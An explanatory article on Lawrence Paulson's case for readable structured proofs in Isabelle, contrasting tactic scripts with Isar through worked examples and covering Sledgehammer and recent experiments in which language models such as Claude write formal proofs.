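# Lawrence Paulson on readable formal proofs, written by people or by machines

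## Tactic scripts and structured proofs

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean, Rocq, HOL Light or Mizar, is a program for writing mathematical proofs and checking them step by step. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to check long, intricate proofs such as those of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and engineers use them to verify processors and operating systems. A formal proof is one written, by a person or another program, in a language precise enough for a proof assistant to check. Whether a person can also follow it depends a good deal on the style its author chooses.

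Lawrence Paulson developed the proof assistant Isabelle in 1986 and has been an emeritus professor at Cambridge since 2024. From 2017 to 2023 he led ALEXANDRIA, a project that used Isabelle to find out how much advanced mathematics a proof assistant could handle. He argues that mathematicians should be able to read formal proofs, and he bases this argument on the difference between two ways of writing them, tactic scripts and structured proofs.

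### The kernel and the tactics

Proof assistants are large programs, so they have bugs. Isabelle's protection against its own bugs goes back to Robin Milner, whose Stanford LCF system of 1972 stored every proof in full and kept running out of memory. For the next system, Edinburgh LCF, Milner used the programming language ML, which lets a programmer restrict a data type so that only a fixed set of functions can create values of that type. He defined a type called thm, for theorem, and made the inference rules of the logic the only functions that can create a thm. One such function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions but has no other way to make a theorem.

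Only the kernel, the sealed part of the system, can certify a theorem, so nobody has to trust the rest. This design also saves memory, because the system needs to keep only the statement of a theorem and can forget the steps that led to it (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019, *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*). Mike Gordon, one of the designers of Edinburgh LCF, compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones (quoted in Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). Rocq and Lean keep a complete record, called the proof object, which a sceptic can check with an independent program. Isabelle's users normally do without one and trust the kernel.

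Kernel rules work forwards, deriving new theorems from ones already proved. People looking for a proof mostly work backwards from what they want to prove, and tactics let them do this. A tactic is a function that takes a goal, meaning a formula together with its assumptions, and returns a list of subgoals that should be enough to establish it. Given the goal "A and B", a simple tactic returns two subgoals, A and B. It also returns a function that later calls the kernel to assemble the theorem "A and B" from the theorems A and B. Tactics lie outside the kernel. A faulty one can waste the user's time, but it can't create a false theorem, because the assembly step would fail.

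### One small theorem in both styles

A tactic script is a proof in the form of a list of commands that transform the current goal. In Isabelle most of these commands begin with the word "apply". Here is a script for the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
lemma "even m ⟹ even n ⟹ even (m + n)" for m n :: nat
  apply (erule evenE)
  apply (erule evenE)
  apply simp
  done
```

The first line contains the theorem, with ⟹ for "implies" and nat for the natural numbers. The rule evenE, from Isabelle's library, replaces the assumption that a number is even with the equation that it equals 2 times some number b. The first "apply" uses that rule on the assumption about m, so the goal is now to show that m + n is even, given that n is even and m = 2b. The second "apply" does the same for n. Since b is already used, Isabelle calls the new number ba, and the assumptions become m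 = 2b and n = 2ba. The last "apply" runs the simplifier, which rewrites the goal with these equations and with library facts about even numbers until nothing remains to prove.

The script contains none of those intermediate goals. Isabelle displays them while it runs the commands, but a reader with only the text has to work them out from the theorem, the name of a rule used twice, and the fact that simplification finished the proof. Anyone who knows evenE can easily do this for three commands, but it is hopeless for three hundred. Paulson and his co-authors compare reading such proofs to "blindfold chess".

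A structured proof has its assumptions, intermediate claims and conclusion written out in nested blocks, each claim with its own justification. Isabelle's language for structured proofs is Isar, short for "intelligible semi-automated reasoning", which Markus Wenzel designed around 1999. The same theorem in Isar:

```
lemma
  fixes m n :: nat
  assumes "even m" and "even n"
  shows "even (m + n)"
proof -
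  obtain i where m: "m = 2 * i" using ‹even m› by (rule evenE)
  obtain j where n: "n = 2 * j" using ‹even n› by (rule evenE)
  have "m + n = 2 * (i + j)" using m n by simp
  then show "even (m + n)" by (rule dvdI)
qed
```

The words "proof" and "qed" open and close a block. "Obtain" introduces a number with a stated property, as a mathematician writes "choose i such that m = 2i". "Have" introduces an intermediate claim, and "show" a claim that settles the goal of the block. "Then" passes the preceding fact on to the next step, "using" supplies further facts, and "by" names the method that justifies the line. The rule dvdI in the last step is the definition of divisibility, by which a number is divisible by 2 if it is 2 times something. Longer proofs also constantly use "fix", which introduces an arbitrary object, and "assume", which introduces a local assumption that holds only inside its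 block.

A reader who has never run Isabelle can find the whole argument in the structured proof, including the equation m + n = 2(i + j), which is the main idea and does not appear in the tactic script. The proof doesn't show how the simplifier establishes that equation, but the reader can check it with pencil and paper. The drawback is length, since Isabelle's simplifier can prove this lemma in one step and no experienced user would write four lines for it.

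The explicit claims also help locate the fault when a proof breaks. In an example from *Apply2Isar* (Binder, Lachnitt and Kosaian, 2026), a lemma L1 derives A from two hypotheses, B1 and B2, and a script applies L1 and then uses a lemma L2 to prove B1. If someone later reorders the hypotheses of L1, B2 becomes the first goal and Isabelle reports an error at L2, even though L2 is sound. Nothing in the script records that its author expected B1 there. In the structured version, the error appears at L1, next to the claim that A follows from B1 and B2, and the rest of the proof still works.

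Scripts have the advantage of speed, because a user can try one command after another and see at once what each does to the goal. Nipkow, in *Structured Proofs in Isar/HOL*, recommends exploring with tactics when the shape of a proof is still unclear, then rewriting the result as a structured text. Binder and colleagues built a tool that automates a version of this rewriting. It replays a script, records the goals after each command and prints them in reverse order as a chain of Isar claims. On thousands of proofs from Isabelle's public archive, it produced a full or partial translation in 95 to 99 per cent of cases. But the tool gives facts labels like "h_2_1" and makes no stylistic choices for the user. Its structured proofs can still be unpleasant to read, because deciding which claims deserve their own line takes judgement.

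### The mean value theorem

Paulson's own demonstration, in a blog post of December 2021, uses a theorem from first-year calculus. Suppose a function φ is continuous on the interval from a to b and has a derivative everywhere between them. The mean value theorem asserts that at some point ξ strictly between a and b the derivative equals the average slope:

φ(b) − φ(a) = (b − a) φ′(ξ)

The standard proof reduces this to Rolle's theorem, which covers the special case of a function with equal values at both ends: somewhere in between, its derivative is zero. So the task is to tilt φ until its ends are level. The Isabelle proof that Paulson walks through in *Readability in proofs* begins by defining the tilted function:

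f(x) = φ(x) − x(φ(b) − φ(a))/(b − a)

With φ(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 2, the average slope is (4 − 0)/2 = 2, so f(x) = x² − 2x, which is 0 at both ends. Its derivative, 2x − 2, is zero at ξ = 1, where the derivative of φ is 2. This equals the average slope, as the theorem requires.

After the definition comes a "have" line with the claim that the derivative of f vanishes somewhere between a and b. The block that proves this claim opens by naming Rolle's theorem, which leaves three conditions to check, and each gets its own "show" line with the condition written out:

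- f has a derivative at every x between a and b, namely φ′(x) minus the average slope. The justification unfolds the definition of f and applies the library's rules for differentiation.
- f(a) = f(b). This is algebra, which the simplifier does.
- f is continuous on the whole interval, by the library's rules for continuity and the assumption about φ.

The block establishes that φ′(ξ) minus the average slope is zero at some point ξ. Multiplying by b − a gives the theorem. This final algebra takes one line of the proof, and Sledgehammer generated the justification for it.

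Sledgehammer is the Isabelle tool that sends a goal to outside automatic provers, such as Vampire and Z3. At a mouse click, it picks out library facts that seem relevant, translates them and the goal for those provers, and runs them. In the early design that Paulson (2022) describes in *Sledgehammer*, the outside prover was used only to find out that a proof existed and which facts it needed. The tool then gave the user a short call to metis, a weaker prover inside Isabelle, listing exactly those facts, and Isabelle proved the goal again through its own kernel. The translation was unsound at first, so the tool regularly returned proofs that failed to run, which inconvenienced users but did not endanger the logic. *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* says the output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted". Later developers removed the unsoundness and added other provers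 and other kinds of justification, including the smt method used in the mean value proof. The names in such a justification mean little to a human reader, though in that proof the missing step is one multiplication.

Paulson compares the formal proof with G. H. Hardy's treatment in the textbook *Pure Mathematics*, which starts with a picture of a curve and the straight line joining its two ends. The theorem means that somewhere the curve's tangent is parallel to that line. Hardy then gives a rigorous proof in a few sentences. He uses a slightly different function, which for φ(x) = x² on the same interval is 2x − x², the negative of f. Hardy's function is always zero at both ends, but the Isabelle proof needs only equal values there. For example, with the same φ on the interval from 1 to 3, f(x) = x² − 4x, which is −3 at each end.

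Paulson concedes that the formal exposition is "not as clear as Hardy's", and it is hard to disagree. It has no picture, and its notation is heavier because Isabelle treats the derivative at a point as a function in its own right (for x² at the point 1, the function that takes y to 2y). "The derivative is zero" therefore becomes an equation between two functions, which would confuse a mathematician new to Isabelle. The formal text still shows the outline of the proof: the choice of f, the appeal to Rolle's theorem and the conditions that justify the appeal. It is fuller than Hardy's in one respect, since Hardy uses Rolle's theorem without confirming that the new function is continuous and differentiable.

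### From Mizar to Isar

This way of writing is older than Isabelle. Andrzej Trybulec began the Mizar system in Białystok, Poland, in the 1970s, and designed it from the start to accept a language close to ordinary mathematical writing. Paulson (2026) contrasts it with AUTOMATH, a Dutch project of the 1960s that aimed for the smallest possible core for expressing mathematics, with little regard for how mathematicians write. His blog post, *Mizar*, published in May 2026, makes amends for leaving the system out of two earlier histories. Mizar has no tactics. The author writes a line and cites the facts it depends on, and a built-in prover checks whether the inference is obvious enough. Few ideas crossed the Iron Curtain in those years, and by Paulson's account Western researchers noticed Mizar only in the 1990s, when the organisers of the QED Manifesto, a proposal to formalise all known mathematics,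 discovered how large its library was.

Isabelle inherited Edinburgh LCF's convention that a proof is a piece of ML code. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) describes Isar as a break with that convention. Mizar's influence on Isar is easy to see in *A comparison of Mizar and Isar* (Wenzel and Wiedijk, 2002), which gives Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes in both languages. Mizar's "consider p such that" becomes "obtain p where" in Isar, "thus" becomes "show", and "let" becomes "fix". The full Mizar file is 44 lines long and the Isar file 95, partly because the Isar file also needed a definition of the factorial and proofs of five lemmas.

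Mizar's language is tied to its own set theory and its one built-in prover. Wenzel built Isar on a few basic operations, such as fixing a variable or making an assumption. These correspond directly to Isabelle's underlying logical framework, so the same language works for every logic that follows the usual rules of natural deduction. An Isar author also names the method for each step, which can be anything from a single rule to a heavy automatic search. Old tactics can be used as methods, so Isabelle kept its automation while changing the form of its proofs.

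Isabelle users adopted structured proofs slowly. In 2002 Isar was already Isabelle's official input language, but Wenzel and Wiedijk noted that many people still wrote only tactic scripts. By 2026, according to Binder and colleagues, the Isabelle community and the editors of its public archive generally preferred structured proofs. Lean also supports nested proof blocks, though Paulson finds that its users seldom write them.

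## Paulson's case for proofs that people can read

Paulson's most basic argument for structured proofs is that a proof is meant to convince people. In *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023), an account of the ALEXANDRIA project, he describes a proof as an argument from agreed assumptions that convinces mathematicians that a claim is true. By strict analogy, a computer proof would convince computers, but Paulson objects that computers are not sentient, so a computer proof still has to convince mathematicians.

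His example is a lemma about polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The derivative of c₀ + c₁x + … + cₙxⁿ is c₁ + 2c₂x + … + ncₙxⁿ⁻¹, so for 5 + 3x + 4x² it is 3 + 8x. The lemma gives the derivative as a sum of the terms (i + 1)cᵢ₊₁xⁱ for i from 0 to n − 1, but differentiating term by term produces a sum of the terms icᵢxⁱ⁻¹ for i from 0 to n. Most of the proof converts this sum into the one in the lemma, in three written-out equations. The first equation drops the term for i = 0, which is zero. The second rewrites the remaining terms using i − 1, and the third renumbers the sum to start from 0.

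The lemma treats n = 0 separately because Isabelle's natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 is 0. Without this special case, which looks fussy on paper, the derivative of the constant c₀ would come out as c₁.

Paulson also uses this lemma to argue that a readable proof gives people a reason to believe the result besides trust in the computer, because they can see the sums change form. Anyone can check the three equations by hand, and a bug in Isabelle would not affect that check. Few people would check thousands of lines this way, though, so reading a long proof amounts to a spot check.

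Mathematicians sometimes accept a result because a computer has checked it. In *Why not just use Lean?*, a blog post of April 2026, Paulson credits the formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture with reducing any remaining doubts about them. Few people can have read those formal proofs line by line. So his first argument works only if "convince" means that the mathematician follows the reasoning.

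### The HOL Light library

In 2017 Paulson was moving a library by hand into Isabelle from HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant. The library contained 289,000 lines and 13,000 theorems, mostly as tactic scripts. Programs could already translate it automatically, but these generally yield "a list of theorem statements but no intelligible proofs", as Paulson complains in *Porting the HOL Light Analysis Library*, the abstract of a talk he gave that year.

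Instead, he used a small program to convert the notation, looked for clues to the structure of each proof, and rebuilt it with Isabelle's automation. When he got stuck, he searched online or formalised a different proof. He ported 50,000 lines this way, on topics such as winding numbers and covering spaces, though he knew only basic topology. He and the other porters also generalised many theorems from n-dimensional space to metric or topological spaces, and the new proofs were typically no longer than the old ones.

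The slides for the talk *Porting HOL Light's Multivariate Analysis Library* (2017) include a fragment of a script whose one real idea is the formula cos z = (e^(iz) + e^(−iz))/2. The formula appears only as the word "ccos" in a list of rewriting rules, and all the other steps are trivial. Another common command selects a fact by its shape, for instance any assumption that begins with three "for all"s. A reader can identify that fact in a proof of 30 lines, but not in one of 1,500.

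Paulson predicts in his abstract that only human-oriented proofs will attract mathematicians. He says even a guarantee of correctness won't impress them unless they can "understand and tinker with their formal proofs".

This prediction doesn't fit later events very well. Mathematicians took up Lean in large numbers, although its users seldom write nested structured proofs. In Paulson's account, Lean caught on because Thomas Hales chose it for a planned library of advanced definitions, Kevin Buzzard tried it for teaching, and the Lean community dropped the preoccupation with constructive proofs that had held Rocq back. Paulson doesn't give readability as a reason. The prediction fits better if "understand and tinker" includes what Lean's users do in their editors, where they can see the current goal after every command.

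### Repair and reuse

Paulson's more practical argument is about maintenance. Proof assistants and their libraries change constantly, which causes old proofs to stop working. Paulson says fear of this "proof rot" is why scripts contain so many trivial steps. After an update, a powerful general-purpose method may leave a slightly different goal and break the rest of the script, so authors prefer weak, predictable commands and have to write more of them. In a structured proof, a failure affects only the line where it occurs. The author can therefore leave obvious steps to powerful methods, and Sledgehammer can often repair a broken line with one click.

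As evidence, Paulson cites Isabelle's public archive, whose maintainers were then looking after 1.5 million lines going back to 2004. But the archive also holds many tactic scripts. About three quarters of the 4,461 that Binder and colleagues tested come from entries first published between 2004 and 2007, and they still run in a recent version of Isabelle. So scripts can remain usable for twenty years, though nobody seems to have measured how much work it takes to maintain them.

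Harrison, whose library Paulson found so hard to read, had compared the two styles in the 1990s. In *Proof Style* he separates how easy a broken proof is to repair from how often proofs break. He thinks structured proofs are clearly easier to repair because people can read them. How often they break depends on the change. Reversing the order of two alternatives in a theorem can break a script but not a structured proof. But a structured proof quotes many formulas in full, and its author may have to edit them all if they change. Harrison calls much of his evidence anecdotal. *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) offers no firmer evidence, arguing by analogy with software that readable proofs should be easier to maintain.

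Structured proofs are also easy to adapt, as Paulson found in *An Experiment* (2021). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the inner product of two vectors: ⟨x, y⟩² ≤ ⟨x, x⟩⟨y, y⟩. Isabelle's library had this abstract version, but Paulson wanted the one about sums of numbers:

(Σ aᵢbᵢ)² ≤ (Σ aᵢ²)(Σ bᵢ²)

He started working through a chain of more general inequalities. After proving one, he tried the easier approach of copying the abstract proof and replacing the inner products with sums.

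The abstract proof defines r as ⟨x, y⟩/⟨y, y⟩ and uses the fact that the inner product of x − ry with itself cannot be negative. This product expands to ⟨x, x⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩²/⟨y, y⟩, and rearranging gives the inequality. The new proof defines r as Σaᵢbᵢ/Σbᵢ² and uses the fact that Σ(aᵢ − rbᵢ)² cannot be negative. For a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), r is 5/10 and the sum is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, which matches the expanded form, 5 − 25/10.

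Paulson had to rework the case where r would involve division by zero. In the abstract proof, that means y = 0. With sums, it means that either every bᵢ is zero or the index set is infinite, because Isabelle gives an infinite sum of this kind the value 0. Most of the rest carried over line by line. A script for the abstract theorem would have helped little, since it would have consisted mostly of the names of rules about inner products, which don't apply to sums. However, this is only one short proof, and Paulson adapted it with the expertise of Isabelle's creator.

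Proofs may also have to move to another system. Paulson (2018) argues in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* that every formal system can be outgrown, so authors should expect their mathematics to migrate one day. A structured proof gives the translator a list of claims to prove again, using whatever methods the new system has.

His later experience with HOL Light supports this. For *Porting the HOL Light metric space library* (2023) he set out to port another 24,000 lines, and often had to run the scripts to find out what they did, occasionally line by line. One of the commands that made them hardest to follow was one he had introduced himself around 1984, which pushes a theorem into the goal so that later commands can work on it. But he rebuilt the proofs mostly with Sledgehammer, and admits that "half the time I had no idea what the actual argument was", adding that he didn't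 really need to know.

Some of the new Isabelle proofs also leave out the argument. One theorem concerns a function that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor k < 1. Such a function cannot leave two different points where they are, because the distance between them would have to be at most k times itself. Sledgehammer found a one-line justification that names a proof method and a few facts but does not show this argument. Isabelle's automation is very strong, and Harrison had warned that strong automation could make "jumps of baffling complexity".

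None of this matters to someone who only wants the theorem in the library. Readability also matters little to the purpose Paulson gives for formalisation in *What is the point of formalising mathematics?* (2022). He calls formalisation an empirical science that tests whether logical systems can handle the mathematics people actually publish, and an unreadable proof could pass that test.

### Where tactic scripts do better

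Paulson accepts that some proofs don't suit the structured style. Formulas that fill a page are common in program verification and sometimes appear when an author expands a mathematical definition. For these, Paulson says, people must fall back on long sequences of commands, or scripts. Harrison explains that nobody wants to write out such a formula at every step, and a reader would struggle to spot the small difference between one version and the next. A command at least shows which part is changing. Scripts also run faster, because the computer has less searching to do. As a rough rule, Harrison recommends structured proofs for pure, abstract mathematics and scripts for "big, ugly, concrete proofs", but notes exceptions such as a largely structured proof about garbage collection (the automatic recycling of a program's memory).

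In ordinary mathematics, scripts are attractive because they are quicker to write, and their defenders can point to other ways of explaining a proof, such as an interactive display. Patrick Massot, a mathematician at Paris-Saclay who uses Lean, cares about explanation as much as Paulson does. In *Why formalize mathematics?* (2021), he ranks it above checking as a reason to formalise, but he has in mind a document whose readers choose how much detail to see.

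Suppose an author wants to prove in Lean that if f is continuous at x₀ and a sequence u converges to x₀, then f(uₙ) converges to f(x₀). Lean displays the objects, the assumptions and the goal, and updates them after every command. Partway through, one assumption is that |f(x) − f(x₀)| < ε whenever |x − x₀| < δ, and the goal is |f(uₙ) − f(x₀)| < ε. When the author applies the assumption, the goal becomes |uₙ − x₀| < δ. A puzzled reader can ask which x Lean used and find that it is uₙ. No proof on paper could repeat all this information at each step, and an Isar text doesn't repeat it either.

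Readers need suitable software to see this information, though. Massot conceded in 2021 that there was no very nice way to present it, especially to people who had not installed Lean. A structured text remains readable even when nobody can run the software any more.

An author can also explain a script in comments, or leave the explanation to the published paper behind it. Harrison dislikes the resulting split between a part for people and a part for the machine. Nobody checks the comments, either, whereas Isabelle checks every claim in a structured proof. Published papers can also be unreliable. Paulson reports that the ALEXANDRIA team's main difficulty was errors and omissions in the proofs they were formalising. One paper on infinite combinatorics had so many errors that a second paper was needed, with a substantially different proof. If someone corrects a proof while formalising it, the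 corrected argument may exist only in the formal version, so a mathematician who wants to learn it has to read it there.

### Readability in Lean

Paulson calls Isabelle "the best choice for legibility", but he concedes that Lean supports nested proof blocks and could be legible as well. He says that Isabelle's users mostly write structured proofs already and that Lean's users should start. He still thinks people should use Lean if their colleagues use it and their prerequisites are in its library.

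Lean users had discussed this six years earlier in *Declarative Lean* (2020), an online thread that Brando Miranda started by asking whether Lean had anything like Isar. Massot replied that Lean's existing commands were enough, and that authors only had to stick to a subset of them. Buzzard took an example from a document Miranda had linked to and wrote it in Lean in both styles. Massot thought that, apart from Lean's greater flexibility, the main difference from Isar was that Lean had no Sledgehammer to prove each small step.

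That would partly explain the habit. An Isabelle user can write a plausible claim and let Sledgehammer look for the justification. If Lean users have to find the justification themselves, every extra claim means more work. Paulson still maintained in 2026 that no other system had anything comparable to Sledgehammer, and if he is right, his complaint about Lean's users is a little harsh.

Mario Carneiro, who also took part in the thread, agreed that in practice nobody can read a script without the program running alongside, but he thought this was easy to fix by processing the finished proofs. The tool by Binder and colleagues does roughly that for Isabelle, and its output shows that recovering the goals is easier than producing something pleasant to read.

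### Proof objects

A proof object is transparent in a different sense, since it records every inference. Paulson thinks this is the wrong kind of transparency. He argues in the April 2026 post that what counts in the end is "a proof text that a human being can actually read". He also considers proof objects a waste of memory, since Milner's design does without them. By his account, Rocq and Lean keep proof objects of tens of megabytes even though they treat all proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable.

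An anonymous commenter, nrds, objected that Paulson misunderstands Lean, which makes the same saving as LCF. The objection is partly right. Lean's kernel checks the proof object of each theorem once, and later proofs refer to the theorem by name without using its proof object. But Lean keeps the objects on disk, so a separate program can check them.

This second check is the best reason for having them, because it can expose a fault in the kernel. Isabelle can produce similar records, but they slow down checking and are off by default, as Binder and colleagues note. Reading a long structured proof is a poor substitute for this check, because one call to the simplifier may stand for hundreds of inferences that the reader never sees. But nobody will learn why a theorem is true from a ten-megabyte proof term, so Paulson is surely right to prefer the structured proof for that purpose.

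### Tests with readers

Paulson's case assumes that people understand structured proofs better than tactic scripts. This is very plausible, but no published experiment seems to have tested it for Isar. The evidence for it consists of examples like his and the experience of users.

The nearest test used proofs in ordinary language. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller and colleagues (2014) compared students who read a structured version of a proof with students who read the usual linear version. Those who read the structured version were better at identifying a good summary. They did somewhat worse, though usually not by a statistically significant margin, on questions about the justification of steps and on transferring the ideas to another setting, which is what Paulson did with Cauchy–Schwarz. But even a linear proof in ordinary language contains its intermediate claims, so it gives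 the reader much more information than a tactic script does.

Binder and colleagues mention a 2025 user study by Shi and colleagues, in which Rocq users had trouble with heavily automated proofs and wanted a tool to break them into simpler steps. Their complaint was about automation, which structured proofs also use. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) is closer to Massot's idea. Its sixteen participants worked with written proofs linked to formal versions, then answered comprehension questions and put the steps of proofs in order. The study compared this with a written proof and a chatbot, so it didn't test tactic scripts either.

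## What happens when machines write the proofs

Paulson first tried to get a machine to write structured proofs nearly twenty years ago. The original plan for Sledgehammer was to give its users full Isar proofs. In 2007, he and Susanto built a prototype that translated an automatic prover's output into Isar, one inference at a time.

### Isar proofs from automatic provers

*Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs*, a mid-2010s paper by Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, gives an example of the prototype's output. The theorem is that X is the union of Y and Z exactly when X contains both sets and lies inside every set V that contains both. The pen-and-paper proof is short. The union clearly has these properties. Conversely, if X has them, take V to be Y ∪ Z. Then X lies inside Y ∪ Z, and since X also contains Y and Z, it equals Y ∪ Z.

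The prototype's proof starts by assuming that the theorem is false, which it splits into six assumptions. It then derives six numbered facts and a contradiction. A typical fact is that Z lies inside v, Y ∪ Z is not X, or Y does not lie inside X. The proof's one real idea is to take V to be Y ∪ Z, but this doesn't appear in the text because it happens inside the justification of fact 9.

Automatic provers nearly always work by contradiction, which is a large part of why their proofs are hard to follow. Some lines are true statements about sets, others follow only from the false assumption, and the reader has to keep track of which is which. A more basic fault was that the prototype often left out type information that Isabelle needed to read the formulas back in, so the proofs failed to run. By contrast, a single call to metis, with the names of four library lemmas, proved the same theorem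 within milliseconds. Sledgehammer's developers shelved the Isar output and settled for one-line justifications.

One-line justifications have problems too. Isabelle has to find the proof again every time it processes the file, and metis sometimes fails on hard goals. Metis also can't do arithmetic, and its list of lemma names doesn't show why the claim is true. So Blanchette and colleagues went back to the original plan.

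Their main change was to turn proofs by contradiction into direct proofs. Suppose a prover has to show that n² is even, given that n is divisible by 4. It assumes that n² is odd, deduces that n is odd, and then deduces that n is not divisible by 4, which contradicts what was given. Reversing each step that depends on the false assumption gives a direct proof: n is divisible by 4, so n is even, so n² is even. Sometimes the contradiction needs two statements that depend on the false assumption, such as "not P" and "not Q". The direct proof then starts from "P or Q" and treats the two cases separately.

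They also merged chains of small steps. In one example, a function swaps the two values of a type, On and Off, and the lemma states that the function never returns its own input. The prover Vampire derives twenty formulas on the way to its contradiction. The final Isar proof has two lines, one stating that swapping Off does not give Off and the other stating the lemma. A person would probably have written one case for Off and one for On, but here the justification for the last line covers the On case without stating it.

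In an evaluation on 2,461 goals, seven provers found 7,893 proofs, and Isabelle could reconstruct 7,838 of them (99.3 per cent). Nearly all needed only a one-line justification, but 104 would have failed without the new Isar proofs. These figures measure only whether Isabelle accepts the output. For readability, the paper has only examples, and they vary a lot. One proof from the public archive is a fairly clear chain of inequalities. Another contains the claim that n − n is less than the length of a non-empty list or n < n, which is true but not something a person would think of writing down.

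### Paulson's experiments with Claude

Language models learn from proofs that people wrote, and their Isabelle proofs look much more like a person's. Paulson reports his trials in *AI and Isabelle*, the slides for a 2026 workshop. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, with tools by Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan that let a model edit a proof inside Isabelle and read the resulting goals.

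Paulson began with Urysohn's metrisation theorem, which gives conditions under which the open sets of a topological space come from some notion of distance. He pasted in the LaTeX source of a textbook proof a few lines at a time. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about two and a half hours, with Claude finishing on its own, and produced a proof of 275 lines. The paper's own machine-written proof of the theorem has 1,196 lines. Much of the difference arises because Paulson's version uses Isabelle's existing library for topological spaces, while the paper's version starts from new definitions.

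A result in combinatorics was much harder. The Ramsey number R(3,6) is 18, which means that any group of 18 people includes three who all know each other or six who are all strangers, but a group of 17 might not. The proof of the claim about 17 depends on reading a diagram, and Paulson didn't attempt it.

Paulson started from a HOL Light proof of Feuerbach's theorem, which states that a triangle's inscribed circle touches the circle through the midpoints of its sides (or coincides with it, if the triangle is equilateral). Claude did most of the port automatically but needed hints, including the goals that HOL Light displays partway through the proof. The proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500, which Paulson blames on "verbose and needless calculations". He cut it to 900, partly automatically.

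Some growth was to be expected in turning a script into a structured proof. The original also uses special tactics for arguments "without loss of generality". For example, its first lemma concerns two circles with radii r₁ and r₂, and the script assumes r₁ ≤ r₂ because swapping the circles changes nothing. Without such tactics, an author may have to prove both cases in full.

Porting the optional stopping theorem went far more smoothly. The theorem is that in a game that never loses the player money on average, a player who stops later can expect at least as large a fortune as one who stops earlier, provided that both stop by some fixed time and neither uses knowledge of the future to decide when. Claude ported the proof from Lean within hours and without help, along with the two library entries it needed. Paulson comments, "I have no idea whether it is correct".

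Isabelle had checked the proof, so his doubt is presumably about the statement and the definitions behind it. For instance, if the translated definition of a stopping rule allowed only times fixed in advance, the result would be nearly trivial, but Isabelle would still certify it. Someone has to read the definitions to find a fault like that, and a readable proof helps only indirectly.

Paulson also worked with Claude on the isoperimetric theorem (among closed curves of a given length, the circle encloses the largest area). The proof needs a lot of library material, and he had to take a much more active part. He cancelled runs that had gone wrong, gave hints, did some of the work by hand and suggested how to reorganise the result.

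Paulson finds that Claude chooses natural names and sensible abbreviations, replaces HOL Light's types with the ones an Isabelle user would expect, and writes idiomatic structured proofs. But he also finds the proofs "needlessly fine-grained", and they can run to thousands of lines, with the same argument repeated for symmetrical cases.

This is one expert's impression of a handful of theorems, but another group came to a similar view. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) had Claude formalise the correctness of an algorithm for choosing which type annotations Isabelle should print. The algorithm comes from the work on Sledgehammer's Isar proofs, where missing annotations had caused a lot of trouble. Claude produced two versions, each about 2,000 lines long and costing about $140. The reviewers found them idiomatic and maintainable, but at times too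 wordy. For example, several proofs by induction were written out case by case when they could have been one line each.

### Tidying with Sledgehammer

Paulson wants people to read machine-written proofs rather than ignore them as programmers ignore compiled code, so somebody has to clean them up. He considers this easy because the proofs are structured. A user can pick a claim with a long proof and run Sledgehammer on it. If Sledgehammer succeeds, the user can replace that proof with one line and leave the rest unchanged.

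However, the shorter text can leave out the argument, as it did in Paulson's proof about functions that shrink distances. In *Theory Urysohn*, part of Isabelle's analysis library, Paulson proves that a continuous function can separate two disjoint closed sets S and T in a normal space. He first claims that some open set U contains S and has a closure disjoint from T. He justifies this with a call to metis that lists five lemma names, after unfolding two more.

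The missing reasoning starts with the complement of T, which is open because T is closed and contains S because S and T are disjoint. In a normal space, whenever a closed set lies inside an open set, there is another open set that contains the closed set and whose closure lies inside the original open set. Applying this to S and the complement of T gives U. A topologist can supply this argument in a few seconds from the claim alone, and would probably prefer the one-line version. A student meeting normal spaces for the first time might not manage it, and lemma names such as Diff_mono and sup_bot_right would not help.

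How much readers lose depends on which steps the user compresses. Most readers won't miss thirty lines of routine algebra, but if the user replaces the step that contains the main idea, the proof is still structured and short yet no longer explains the theorem. Sledgehammer doesn't distinguish between these steps, since it looks only for some proof that Isabelle will accept. The user has to read the long version first to decide which steps to compress.

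Sledgehammer also works on one claim at a time. It can shorten each of two blocks that prove mirror images of the same fact, but it won't replace both with a single lemma. Duplication is half of Paulson's complaint about Claude's proofs, and removing it takes a person, or a model with the right instructions. His port of Feuerbach's theorem suggests that tidying has limits, since it was still four times as long as the original after cleaning.

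### A topology textbook

Bryant and colleagues made Sledgehammer part of the writing process, on a much larger scale. They had language models formalise the general topology in James Munkres's textbook *Topology*, which takes up 7,956 lines of LaTeX. The result is 85,472 lines of Isabelle with 806 proved results, written in 24 active days. No human wrote any of the lines. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs*, reports 78,277 lines in 19 active days, apparently from before the last proofs were complete. The project cost about $160 in subscription fees.

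Without guidance, the models tended to write a claim and immediately guess a proof method for it, and one careless call to a powerful method could keep Isabelle searching for minutes. The team therefore had them follow a strict routine. The model first writes only the skeleton of a proof, a series of claims each followed by "sorry", a placeholder that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. Isabelle checks the skeleton's structure. Sledgehammer then uses automatic provers to try to fill all the gaps in one pass. The model splits any claim Sledgehammer can't prove into smaller ones and tries again.

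This routine produces very uniform text, with more than 16,000 "have" lines. It also breaks the work into many small lemmas, on average about three for each result in the book. The proof of the Baire category theorem is 62 lines long, but the section leading up to it has 2,907. The main theorems therefore have short, readable proofs that combine named lemmas, and a reader who wants only the outline can stop there.

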